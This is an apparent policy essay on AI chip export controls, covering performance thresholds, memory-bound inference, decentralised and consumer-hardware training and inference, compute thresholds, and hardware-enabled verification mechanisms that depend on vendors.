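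The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added memory speed to the rules, but only as a guide to licensing. If a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and it exchanges less than 6,500 gigabytes a second with DRAM (ordinary memory chips, including HBM), officials consider a sale to China case by case instead of refusing it by default. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a post from a company that installs AI hardware, lists AMD's MI325X with a TPP of 20,800, less than 1% below the limit, and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Since the rule names the MI325X and the H200 as examples, officials probably fitted the limits to products they had already decided to allow.

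The change did not alter the definition of a restricted chip, so fast memory alone still does not make a chip restricted. The November 2026 rule on remote access measures only arithmetic. According to Morrison Foerster, its limit for a data centre that serves Chinese companies is a combined TPP of 12 million, and it applies to chips in the restricted category. IFP places the H20 outside that category. If that is still correct, a data centre abroad could rent any number of H20s to Chinese companies without reaching the limit.

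### Why generating text depends on memory

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's weights from memory and does one multiplication and one addition with each. A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each therefore needs 70 gigabytes of reading and 140 billion operations per token. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second and performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

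- Reading takes 70 / 3,350 of a second, or 21 milliseconds.
- Arithmetic takes 0.14 / 1,979 of a second, or 0.07 milliseconds.

The arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. An H20 has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it takes 17.5 milliseconds per token. That is 57 tokens a second, compared with 48 for the H100. This matches IFP's finding that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference.

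Engineers describe this with the roofline model:

**attainable speed = min(C, I × B)**

C is the chip's top arithmetic speed, B is its memory speed, and I is the number of operations the program does for each byte it reads. When I × B is smaller than C, the program is memory-bound, and a vendor can reduce C to I × B without slowing the program. In the example, I is 2, so the H20 needs only 8 trillion operations a second to generate text for one user at full speed. That is a TPP of 64, which is lower than a recent phone chip's. Any limit on arithmetic speed low enough to prevent this kind of use would also restrict phones.

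Commercial services usually process requests in groups, so the chip reads the weights once for the whole group, which raises I. In this simple model, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous requests and the H100 at about 295. The H100 is faster from about 45 requests on, so a 20% advantage is close to the best case for the H20. But the chip also has to read stored data for each conversation (the key-value cache), which different requests can't normally share. This cache grows with the length of the text, so long answers can keep even a large group memory-bound.

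When reading a prompt, by contrast, the chip can process all the tokens together. A prompt of 2,000 tokens requires 280 trillion operations, which take an H100 0.14 seconds and an H20 0.95 seconds. Training also processes many tokens together, so the H20 is a poor chip for it.

### How the H20 became a problem

The 2023 test was meant to restrict chips for training large models, and the H20 was weak enough at training to meet that aim. But developers then began to use inference to make models too. IFP points out that they now use it to write training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Models also reason at length before they answer, which takes more inference.

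By early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion. The US government stopped the sales by using an older restriction on chips for Chinese supercomputers, which also applies to less powerful chips, and left the formulas unchanged. IFP calculates that to comply with this restriction, the buyers would have had to spread their order over about 500 data centres with fewer than 2,700 H20s each. Nvidia, which had designed the chip to meet the published limits, took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use.

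### Designs that fit the formula badly

Groq's chips hold a model's weights in on-chip memory called SRAM, which takes up a lot of space. The first chip holds only 230 megabytes but reads them at 80 terabytes a second, about 17 times the H200's rate. It performs 750 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 6,000 and it needs a licence. But it has no DRAM, so its DRAM bandwidth is zero, and the January 2026 rule would allow it the more lenient review despite its fast memory.

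A version of Groq's chip with a quarter of the arithmetic performance would score 1,500, which would free it from the 2023 restrictions, and it could keep its full memory speed. A buyer would need more than 300 of them to hold the 70-billion-weight model, which limits the danger but doesn't remove it. Officials could count SRAM bandwidth as well, but they would also need to set a minimum SRAM capacity. Otherwise the rule would cover most ordinary processors, which contain small amounts of very fast SRAM.

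Cerebras's wafer-sized chips exposed a flaw in the 2022 test. Gupta and Reddie (2023), in *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls*, compare the company's WSE-2 with the A100. The WSE-2 has 123 times as many cores, and 40 gigabytes of SRAM to the A100's 40 megabytes. Because it holds so much data on one piece of silicon, the speed of its links to other chips hardly matters for many programs. Gupta and Reddie conclude that Cerebras could export the WSE-2 without a licence.

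The 2023 test closed this gap by dropping the condition on links. The WSE-2 has 123 times as many cores as an A100, so it could score below 4,800 only if each core had less than 1% of the speed of an A100 core. A wafer-sized chip's large area may give it a low density, but a high total is enough for the test to cover it.

Processing prompts and generating answers on separate machines also lets vendors sell a different chip for each job. A chip for prompts needs fast arithmetic but can use cheap memory. Nvidia's Rubin CPX, announced in September 2025, is a prompt chip that uses graphics memory instead of HBM. A chip for answers needs fast memory but less arithmetic. A rule that restricts only chips with both fast arithmetic and fast memory would cover neither chip, much as the 2022 test did not cover the H800. The 2023 test covers a fast prompt chip but may not cover the answer chip.

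Companies already sell SRAM-based and wafer-sized chips for running large models, but optical and brain-inspired chips are mostly still in the laboratory. Optical processors do arithmetic with light. The American company Lightmatter ran standard AI models on one in 2025, but its main business is optical links between ordinary chips. The German company Q.ANT has delivered small optical processors to a supercomputing centre. Brain-inspired chips use artificial neurons that send a signal only when they receive enough input. Intel's Loihi 2 is a research chip of this kind, and the Australian company BrainChip sells much smaller ones for sensors. No developer is known to have trained a leading language model on optical or brain-inspired chips.

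The 2022 test covered unconventional chip designs more clearly than the 2023 test that replaced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security named optical, analogue and spiking (brain-inspired) units in the 2022 text, and scored analogue units by multiplying their trillions of operations a second by 8. An analogue chip that the start-up Mythic designed for cameras performs about 25 trillion, so it scored about 200, far too low to be restricted. The 2023 test applies to chips with "one or more digital processing units", and its formula has no term for analogue arithmetic, so a purely optical processor might fall outside it. But most chips of these kinds also contain digital circuits, and the accompanying notes still list "in-memory processors", so lawyers could argue either way about whether the test covers them.

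The Bureau of Industry and Security simplified the formula because exporters had complained that they could calculate the score in several ways. This made the test clearer for the chips on sale in 2023 but vaguer for others. Even a formula that included brain-inspired chips would give them scores far above their normal speed, because it assumes that every unit works at once, while these chips save energy by leaving most of their neurons idle.

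### Remedies and their costs

To keep the rules current, Gupta and Reddie propose that the government update the limits every two years and reconsider the measurements every five, with advice from a panel of experts. A two-year schedule would have been too slow for the H800 and the H20. The 2022 test lasted a year, and the government halted H20 sales 18 months after the 2023 test appeared.

More frequent changes are harder on sellers. One company told the Bureau of Industry and Security that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule, and that others might refuse legal sales to be safe. Companies also asked for more notice, but notice gives buyers time to stockpile. IFP reports that news of the controls on HBM leaked nearly six months before they took effect, and that Huawei used the time to buy a year's supply. Reviews can also loosen controls. Jeffrey Kessler,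 who runs the bureau, defended the decision to allow H200 sales by saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

A schedule can make rule changes predictable. US rules require foundries to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted accelerator unless they have grounds to think otherwise. One such ground is that the finished chip has no HBM and a transistor count within a set limit, which is 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029 on, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. A transistor count works for any architecture, but it is a crude guide to what a chip can do. Groq's first chip, with about 27 billion transistors and no HBM, would meet both conditions, although its TPP would still make it a restricted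 chip.

Officials could also test several measurements at once and restrict a chip that exceeds the limit on any of them. IFP suggests adding memory bandwidth to TPP and density, which would have covered the H20. A vendor would then have to weaken a chip on every measure, not just the one it could most easily give up. However, such a rule would cover more products that nobody meant to restrict, and exporters would have more to calculate. Vendors will also still design chips to stay under the limits. Nvidia slowed its RTX 4090 gaming card for China until its TPP fell below 4,800, and the H20's TPP was 32 points below the milder category's threshold of 2,400.

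Measuring performance on real tasks would get closer to what officials care about. Gupta and Reddie would make companies enter MLPerf, a set of industry speed tests, before they could get an export licence. But an exporter wants a low score, so it could submit slow software and improve it after the sale. Officials would need engineers who could get the best performance out of every new chip. The independent laboratories that the Bureau of Industry and Security requires for H200 exports have an easier job, since they only check a sample of chips against the specifications in the application. Tests on real tasks also go out of date. In 2023 Gupta and Reddie considered image recognition the main use for Cerebras's chip, but the company now sells its chips largely for running language models.

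Another approach is to make the rule depend on use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts data centres that run commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. Whatever the chip's design, this exempts a use that officials consider harmless, but somebody has to check that the data centres aren't also training language models on the same chips.

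Restricting products by name is faster than any of these. A letter to Nvidia was enough to stop the H20, and a letter can restrict a chip that no formula covers. But vendors can't plan around a letter they haven't received, and the surprise can be expensive, as it was with the H20. Names are also easy to change. Exporters of H200s and similar chips now have to explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch, which makes it harder to sell a different chip under an approved name. Letters work best as a supplement to a formula, for the few large vendors that officials already watch.

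Controls on memory do not depend on how a chip calculates. Since December 2024 HBM has had its own entry on the control list, which Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* gives as 3A090.c. The entry did not apply to HBM already attached to an accelerator such as the H20. As an alternative to its bandwidth limit, IFP proposes restricting every data-centre chip that carries controlled HBM. Inspectors could check this easily because the memory is visible. The rule would also restrict some quite slow chips. It would miss chips that use SRAM or graphics memory, which would give vendors a reason to develop more of them.

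Controls on chipmaking tools depend least on chip architecture, because nearly every competitive design needs advanced wafers. They also affect phone makers and need allies' consent, and they don't stop every unusual design. Groq's first chip used a 14-nanometre process, which SMIC has run for years, so a Chinese company could have a similar chip made on machines SMIC already has. Tool controls limit how many such chips China can make and affect how much electricity they use. They don't restrict the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia, so the US government would still need a legal definition for those.

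## What scattered and consumer hardware can train and run

Clusters of ordinary workstations helped to defeat the supercomputer controls. Scattered or consumer hardware might do the same to controls on AI chips, depending on whether it is used to train models or to run them. A few desktop computers can already run models some months behind the best. But nobody has trained a leading model over the ordinary internet, and the largest attempt used about a thousandth of the computing power of the largest centralised run of 2025.

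### Why training needs fast connections

When several groups of chips train one model, each group usually keeps its own copy of the model and computes a gradient from its share of each batch of text. The groups then average their gradients and apply the result, so that all the copies are identical before the next batch. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, an article from the AI policy news site Transformer, says that the chips have to update one another several times a second.

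Each exchange involves as many numbers as the model has weights, which is far too much data for a home connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates the time needed for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights that needed about 235,000 updates. With 32 bits per number and an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, one exchange takes about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years. To finish each exchange within ten minutes, a model could have at most 600 million weights.

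### How low-communication training works

Low-communication training lets the copies drift apart for a while. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains alone on its own data for H steps and ends up with slightly different weights, θₘ.
3. Each site sends out the total change, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
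4. All M sites average these changes and start the next round from the result.

In its simplest form, the update is

**new θ = θ − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M**

Suppose a weight starts the round at 0.50, and three sites move it to 0.44, 0.48 and 0.40. The decreases are 0.06, 0.02 and 0.10, which average 0.06. If α is 1, every site starts the next round at 0.44. DiLoCo gets better results than plain averaging by adding momentum, which carries some of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one.

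The DiLoCo paper found that H could be as high as 500 with only a small loss of quality. That would reduce the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example to about ten, and the remaining reduction has to come from compression. Sites can send each number with fewer bits, or send only the largest changes and save the others for a later round.

A model loses more quality as its training is spread across more sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the pattern holds, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times as many operations as a centralised run to reach the same quality.

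Google's newer version also copes with sites that are slow or break down. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), each site sends the model to a central program in 24 pieces, one per step. After a short grace period, the program merges whatever has arrived, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, eight loosely linked groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training.

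Model quality was also about the same. A model with 5 billion weights averaged 69.8 on a set of language tests when eight groups trained it with simulated failures, and 70.1 when Google trained it the ordinary way without failures. Models with up to 9 billion weights also matched ordinarily trained ones, with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. This doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI's penalty, since a 1.5-fold difference in compute may be too small to show up in such averages.

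Douillard and colleagues also trained one model on two kinds of TPU, with the slowest group running 18% slower than the fastest. A developer can add old chips to a run without slowing down the new ones, which should worry anyone who hopes that old chips will drop out of use.

### The largest runs over the internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest completed training run that anyone could join. The run trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens of text. Participants joined and left as they liked, and a blockchain system paid them. A checking program tested whether each participant's update improved the model and chose up to 20 updates per round. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with about 17 in a typical round.

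Each site sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This shrank an update from 288 gigabytes to about 2 gigabytes. The sites trained for 30 steps between exchanges, so in total each one sent about 4,400 times less data than if it had sent a full 32-bit gradient at every step. They computed for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds on the exchange, which left the chips busy 94.5% of the time. (These figures don't quite fit the upload speed of 110 megabits a second that the paper gives, at which 2 gigabytes would take well over two minutes. The connections were probably faster than that, or the paper means megabytes.)

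Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators, which together rent for about $50 an hour, so none of this happened on home computers.

Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a way to use smaller machines. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, divided a model with 100 billion weights into 16 consecutive parts and put each on a single A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020. It ran three of these chains, using 48 chips in five American data centres. The chips in a chain must constantly pass on intermediate results, so Macrocosmos compressed those 64-fold, from 141 megabytes to 2.2. The run reached about 65% of the speed of the same chips in one place.

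Orion-100B was a test of the system, and Macrocosmos stopped it after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. At 9,000 tokens a second, it would have needed almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did. More chains would shorten that time. The run provides little evidence of how good a finished model would be.

The table compares these runs with some others. Most of its operation counts come from a standard estimate of six operations per active weight per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

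| Run | Hardware | Weights | Tokens | Operations | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 112 H100s over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 |
| Consilience (2025) | Approved participants over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | About 160 B200s over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 67.1 |
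| Orion-100B (2026) | 48 A100s in five data centres | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | – |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Meta's own cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10²³ | 65.6 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | xAI's own cluster | – | – | 5 × 10²⁶ | – |

Covenant-72B did about as well as Llama 2, a centrally trained model of similar size, on some tests and slightly worse on others. That is a big improvement on Consilience, whose score was no better than guessing. But Llama 2 was already behind the best models when Meta released it in 2023. Projects outside the big companies can train on a larger scale with donated hardware. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model with 535 billion weights, 23 billion of them active for any one token. Training it on the planned 18 trillion tokens would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B.

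### How far internet training can grow

The largest training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the largest centralised runs have recently grown 5-fold a year. Epoch AI calculates that if both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. It thinks bandwidth is unlikely to prevent this, because developers have not yet combined all the known ways to use less of it.

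Gathering enough chips is the harder problem. Epoch AI uses two earlier projects as guides. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. A network of that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, 40 times as many as Covenant-72B needed and twice the EU's threshold. The Bitcoin network contains about $30 billion of equipment. Its machines can't train models, but the same money would buy a site big enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. People bought that equipment because mining is profitable, and it isn't clear that lending chips to a training run would be nearly as profitable.

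Epoch AI concludes from these cases that internet runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that they could keep growing fast for three to six years. That period looks too long, because runs that grow 20-fold a year would be 5,000 times larger after only 2.8 years. By then, centralised runs that grow fivefold a year would be almost 100 times larger than Grok 4's, and still about 16 times larger than the biggest internet run. So Epoch AI's main conclusion, that internet training is unlikely to catch up this decade, seems right and perhaps even cautious.

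Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across scattered machines than the first stage of training. Most of the work is writing answers, which many machines can do separately, even with a version of the model that is a few updates old. In its INTELLECT-2 run, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines over the internet to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights. The machines that wrote answers used four times as much compute as the ones that trained the model on those answers. If developers keep moving compute from the first stage to reinforcement learning, a larger share of training will suit scattered machines. But Prime Intellect trained its next and larger model, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

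Training over the internet weakens rules that target data centres more than rules that target chips. Covenant-72B was not trained in one large data centre that a regulator could notice, and a cloud provider that rented out eight of the chips would have seen only a small customer. But the B200 chips used in the training came from Nvidia and TSMC, export rules cover them, and a chip registry would list each one.

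### One company, many sites

Large companies can scatter their training too. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a governance paper, treats this separately from community projects on the internet. A company that owns several data centres can connect them with its own optical fibre, so it doesn't need to save much bandwidth.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a training run that needs 10 gigawatts, more than any one place in the United States can easily supply. The run is divided among 23 sites near existing gas power plants, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The sites exchange full gradients after every batch, as in ordinary training. Each exchange takes less than a quarter of a second, while computing each batch takes about five seconds, so at worst a 100-day run takes five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million,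 less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

The smallest of these sites would draw 300 megawatts and hold about 110,000 GPUs. Satellites and electricity companies could easily find it. A rule applied to each building separately would underestimate the run's size, but the US rule on remote access already counts chips across linked sites. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get the power.

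### What a desktop can run

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. In October 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has more than 800 billion weights. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) shows the model running on four Mac Studios, Apple's high-end desktop computers, at over 36 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

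The model's design makes this possible. Only 40 billion of its weights are active for any one token, according to Voorhees (2026), in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model*. If each weight takes half a byte, the computers need over 400 gigabytes of memory to hold the model but read only about 20 gigabytes per token. A Mac Studio can have 512 gigabytes of memory, which is slower than an accelerator's but much larger. The computers are still expensive for a hobbyist. Geerling, in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, gives prices for an earlier set of four that add up to about $39,600.

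A single gaming card can run only smaller models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that an RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the true lag might be longer, because developers of small models often tune them for particular tests. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026), who promotes local AI, forecasts that the same card will match GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model from 2026, in about 18 months, which suggests that the lag is longer.

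In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a combined index of tests, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a leading model from 3.4 months earlier. If Osman is right, the best models a gaming card can run will therefore be about 21 months behind the leaders. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag for the best models with downloadable weights at four months in 2026, up from three in October 2025, but many of those models are too large for one card.

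Measuring the gap in months can make it look small. When GLM-5.2 scored 51, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. Desktops are also slow for large jobs. At 36 tokens a second, four Mac Studios generating one answer at a time would take about 320 days to produce a billion tokens. Someone who wants thousands of copies of a model to do research together still needs a data centre.

### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

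Better training methods reduce the compute that a given ability requires. If the requirement falls by a factor of *a* each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor of F is:

**years = ln(F) / ln(a)**

For the range of 3 to 60 that Barnett cites, this gives:

| Fall in required compute | At 3-fold a year | At 10-fold a year | At 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
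| 100-fold | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |

The estimates probably differ so much because they measure different things, such as performance on different tests of ability. Progress in predicting ordinary text tends to look slow and steady, while progress on a mathematics or programming test can look very fast, especially once developers start training for that kind of test.

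Estimates also depend on which improvements they count. A narrow estimate includes only better pretraining methods, while a broad one adds better data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Longer reasoning, however, shifts some of the computation from training to use.

How an estimate treats distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's answers, can also change the result greatly. Suppose a developer spends 10²⁶ operations on a large model and then 10²⁴ on a small one that learns to match it. The requirement has fallen 100-fold if the estimate counts only the small model, but not at all if it also counts the large one. Counting both is more useful to a government that wants to stop anyone from reaching an ability for the first time, while counting only the small model is more useful once the large one is available to learn from.

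Internet training runs are growing while the compute needed to reach a given level of ability is falling, and both trends narrow the gap to existing large models. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. If internet runs grow 20-fold a year and the requirement falls 3-fold, the compute gap to Grok 4's level of ability shrinks 60-fold a year and closes in 1.7 years. If internet runs stop growing once they are 50 times larger than Covenant-72B, the gap still closes in 2.7 years. These estimates are optimistic because they ignore the losses from low-communication training and assume that the best methods become public. Still, internet projects could reach the abilities of 2025's largest model within a few years, even if they never catch up with the leaders.

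### The dispute over training-compute thresholds

A fixed threshold such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations goes out of date in two ways. Ansari notes that the compute for leading models has doubled about every six months, so the threshold covers more and more models, many of them no longer remarkable. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for any given ability, eventually to below the threshold. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's number to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. The AI Act allows changes but has no formula for them. Raising the threshold fixes the first problem but worsens the second, because models with more ability can then fall below it.

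Sara Hooker, who proposed the idea of the hardware lottery, criticised such thresholds in a 2024 essay, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can predict well which abilities will appear at which scale. Small models have often beaten older ones many times their size. A count of training operations is also a poor guide to the quality of the data or how long a model reasons before it answers.

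Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, objects more broadly that AI is one more product of distributed computing, the worldwide combination of devices, networks, data and software. On this view, governing AI in general would require controlling all of these, which Mueller considers impractical and undesirable. Mueller thinks governments should regulate particular uses instead.

Mueller's argument applies well to running models but poorly to training leading ones. No government could keep Muse Spark Open off desktop computers without controlling those computers, whereas a few companies train the leading models at a few very large sites.

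Defenders of compute thresholds can also accept much of Hooker's argument. Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is, but the strongest models still come from the largest clusters, whose owners benefit from better training methods as well. Control over the frontier should therefore last longer than control over any fixed ability. A regulator that wants to examine new abilities before they spread can keep using compute to decide where to look, provided it raises the threshold as the leading developers advance.

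That is enough for reporting and testing rules, but it doesn't help a treaty that must permanently keep one dangerous ability out of reach. Barnett argues that such a treaty would have to keep lowering its threshold and monitoring smaller clusters, and would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU could train a dangerous model. Barnett's plan therefore also restricts research, which would be much more intrusive than counting chips.

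For now, strong models reach desktops mainly because companies with large clusters publish their weights, as Meta did with Muse Spark Open. A government that wanted to slow the spread of an ability would have the most influence before the release, while a developer it can identify still holds the weights. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive, and chip controls can't recall copies once they are out.

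## Controls built into chips when vendors leave or designs change

An export licence covers a sale, but a smuggler can move the chip afterwards. A hardware-enabled mechanism stays with the chip and can report or limit its use for years. Throughout that time, someone, usually the vendor, must run servers, guard cryptographic keys and fix firmware. If the vendor goes bankrupt, as two makers of Lisp machines did, the control may stop working. New vendors may also sell chips that the control doesn't work on.

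### How the main mechanisms work

A location check relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the exchange takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most this many kilometres away:

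**d = 200 × t / 2**

A reply within 2 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. A reply from Beijing to a server in Singapore would take at least 45 milliseconds. The chip's owner can't speed up a reply much (a radio link could be about 50% faster than fibre), so a fast reply proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply proves very little about the chip's location, because the owner may have delayed it.

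Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centres in the same city.

Nvidia already offers something close to this in Fleet Intelligence, free software that it introduced in 2025. The software estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, but gave no start date. The software covers over 100,000 data-centre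 GPUs, which probably account for less than 2% of the computing capacity Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

Attestation is a chip's signed report of its own state. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of its firmware, signs it and sends it to a checker, who compares it with the vendor's list of valid fingerprints. Nvidia's data-centre chips have been able to do this since the H100, and the Fleet Intelligence tool also uses cryptography to verify that GPUs are intact, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). These reports don't yet provide reliable evidence of how much training a chip has done. Ansari notes that the H100 has counters for operations, memory use and power, but they were designed for debugging, and an owner can access them through the firmware.

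Renewable licences would let a regulator stop a chip, not just observe it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe chips that would run only while they hold a valid licence. In a design by James Petrie, one of the co-authors, it would work like this:

1. The chip has an allowance of computation, which falls as it works.
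2. When the allowance runs low, the chip generates a random number, and the owner sends it to the licensor.
3. The licensor signs the number together with a new allowance.
4. The chip checks the signature against a public key stored in its circuits and resumes work.

The random number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. The chip needs no internet connection because the owner can carry the licence to it on a memory stick. Petrie would put about 10,000 security blocks on each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would add at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

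The most ambitious proposal is a guarantee processor, a second processor sealed in the same enclosure as the accelerator. All instructions and data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through it, so it could count operations or enforce a limit on them. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the accelerator down. Ansari cites a finding by Barnett and colleagues that on-chip mechanisms like these have no working prototypes.

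All four mechanisms also have to resist tampering. Ansari argues that nobody can make tampering impossible, so a realistic standard is to make it visible to inspectors, as in nuclear verification.

### What the vendor has to keep doing

| Mechanism | State in December 2026 | What somebody has to keep supplying |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | In use on some Nvidia chips | Landmark servers, a record of where each chip should be, firmware fixes |
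| Signed report | Built into current data-centre chips | Certificates for the chips' keys, a list of valid firmware, signed updates |
| Renewable licence | Design on paper | The signing key, a service that issues licences, new registrations after repairs |
| Guarantee processor | Design on paper | Signed rule changes, firmware fixes, new seals after repairs |

Location checks and signed reports would fail gradually without a vendor. Anyone who has the chips' public keys can keep checking signatures, and another organisation can run the landmark servers. But the chips accept only firmware signed by the vendor, so nobody can fix a flaw discovered after the vendor has gone. Licences would fail on a known date, when the last allowance ran out.

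Petrie's design depends especially heavily on one key pair. It stores the public key in mask ROM, which the factory writes permanently, so that an owner can't substitute another key. But nobody can license those chips again if the licensor loses the matching private key, or revoke that key if a thief copies it.

### A chip whose maker goes bankrupt

Suppose a company sells 200,000 accelerators in 2030, each about as fast as an H100. Each chip answers a location check every month and needs a new licence every 90 days. In 2033 the company files for bankruptcy.

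The administrators now have to keep the licence service running, although it may bring in no money. If they shut it down, every chip stops within 90 days. The engineers who understand the firmware start to leave. The signing key is a company asset, and a bidder may want it because whoever holds it can switch off 200,000 chips.

Selling the vendor avoids the sudden stop but may move the key to another country, as SoftBank's purchase of Graphcore would have done if Graphcore's chips had needed licences. The original government could then enforce its rules only if the new owner cooperated.

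Some household devices that depend on a vendor's servers have already lost them. Nest, a Google company, bought the maker of Revolv, a $300 device that controlled lights and locks. In May 2016 it shut down Revolv's servers, and the devices stopped working. Insteon, another home automation company, turned off its servers without warning in April 2022. That June, a group of customers bought the company, which gave them everything they needed to restore the service.

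A regulator could plan for a vendor's failure by having an independent trustee hold a copy of the signing key and release it if the vendor fails, so that licences could still be issued. To reduce the risk of theft, the vendor could divide the key among five trustees so that any three can sign together. The trustees could then still sign if two of them disappeared, and a thief would need to steal three shares. Fixing firmware requires more than a key, so the trustees would also need the source code, test machines and people who know how to use them.

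A public body could take over the whole service or run it from the start. It is less likely to go bankrupt, and it has a reason to keep supporting old chips that no longer make money. But foreign buyers would know that a government agency could switch off their data centres. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends a compromise for location checks, in which an independent organisation certified by the US Commerce Department runs the servers. CSET wants this mainly to avoid conflicts of interest, but it would also protect the servers from a vendor's bankruptcy.

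If nobody takes over, what happens depends on the chips' design. Chips that stop working without a licence stay under control, but owners who may have done nothing wrong lose the use of them. Buyers would foresee that risk and prefer large vendors, which would make it harder for new companies to compete with Nvidia. Chips that keep working without a licence are better for owners, but the bankruptcy releases all 200,000 from control at once. A buyer who wanted to escape control could buy from a weak vendor and wait for it to fail.

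Engineers could also choose a middle option, such as the encrypted connections O'Gara and colleagues discuss, which limit how many accelerators can work together. For example, a chip without a licence could keep running in groups of up to eight, which would be enough for many companies that only run models. This limit wouldn't prevent all large-scale training, since Covenant-72B was trained by sites that needed only eight accelerators each.

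For a control that can stop chips, the best combination seems to be having trustees hold the licence key, with the group limit as a fallback. A location check only provides information, so there is little reason to disable a chip just because its vendor no longer runs the server. The vendor has to make these choices before the chip goes to the factory, because nobody can replace a key in mask ROM later.

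### One rule for many designs

Even a perfect control in every Nvidia chip would leave roughly a third of the world's computing capacity uncovered. Each additional designer needs its own security engineers, keys and tests. The cost is small for a company that sells millions of chips but can be serious for a start-up that sells a few thousand.

A company that designs its own chips, as Google does with its TPUs, would be vouching for itself if it held all the keys, so an independent organisation would have to hold at least some of them.

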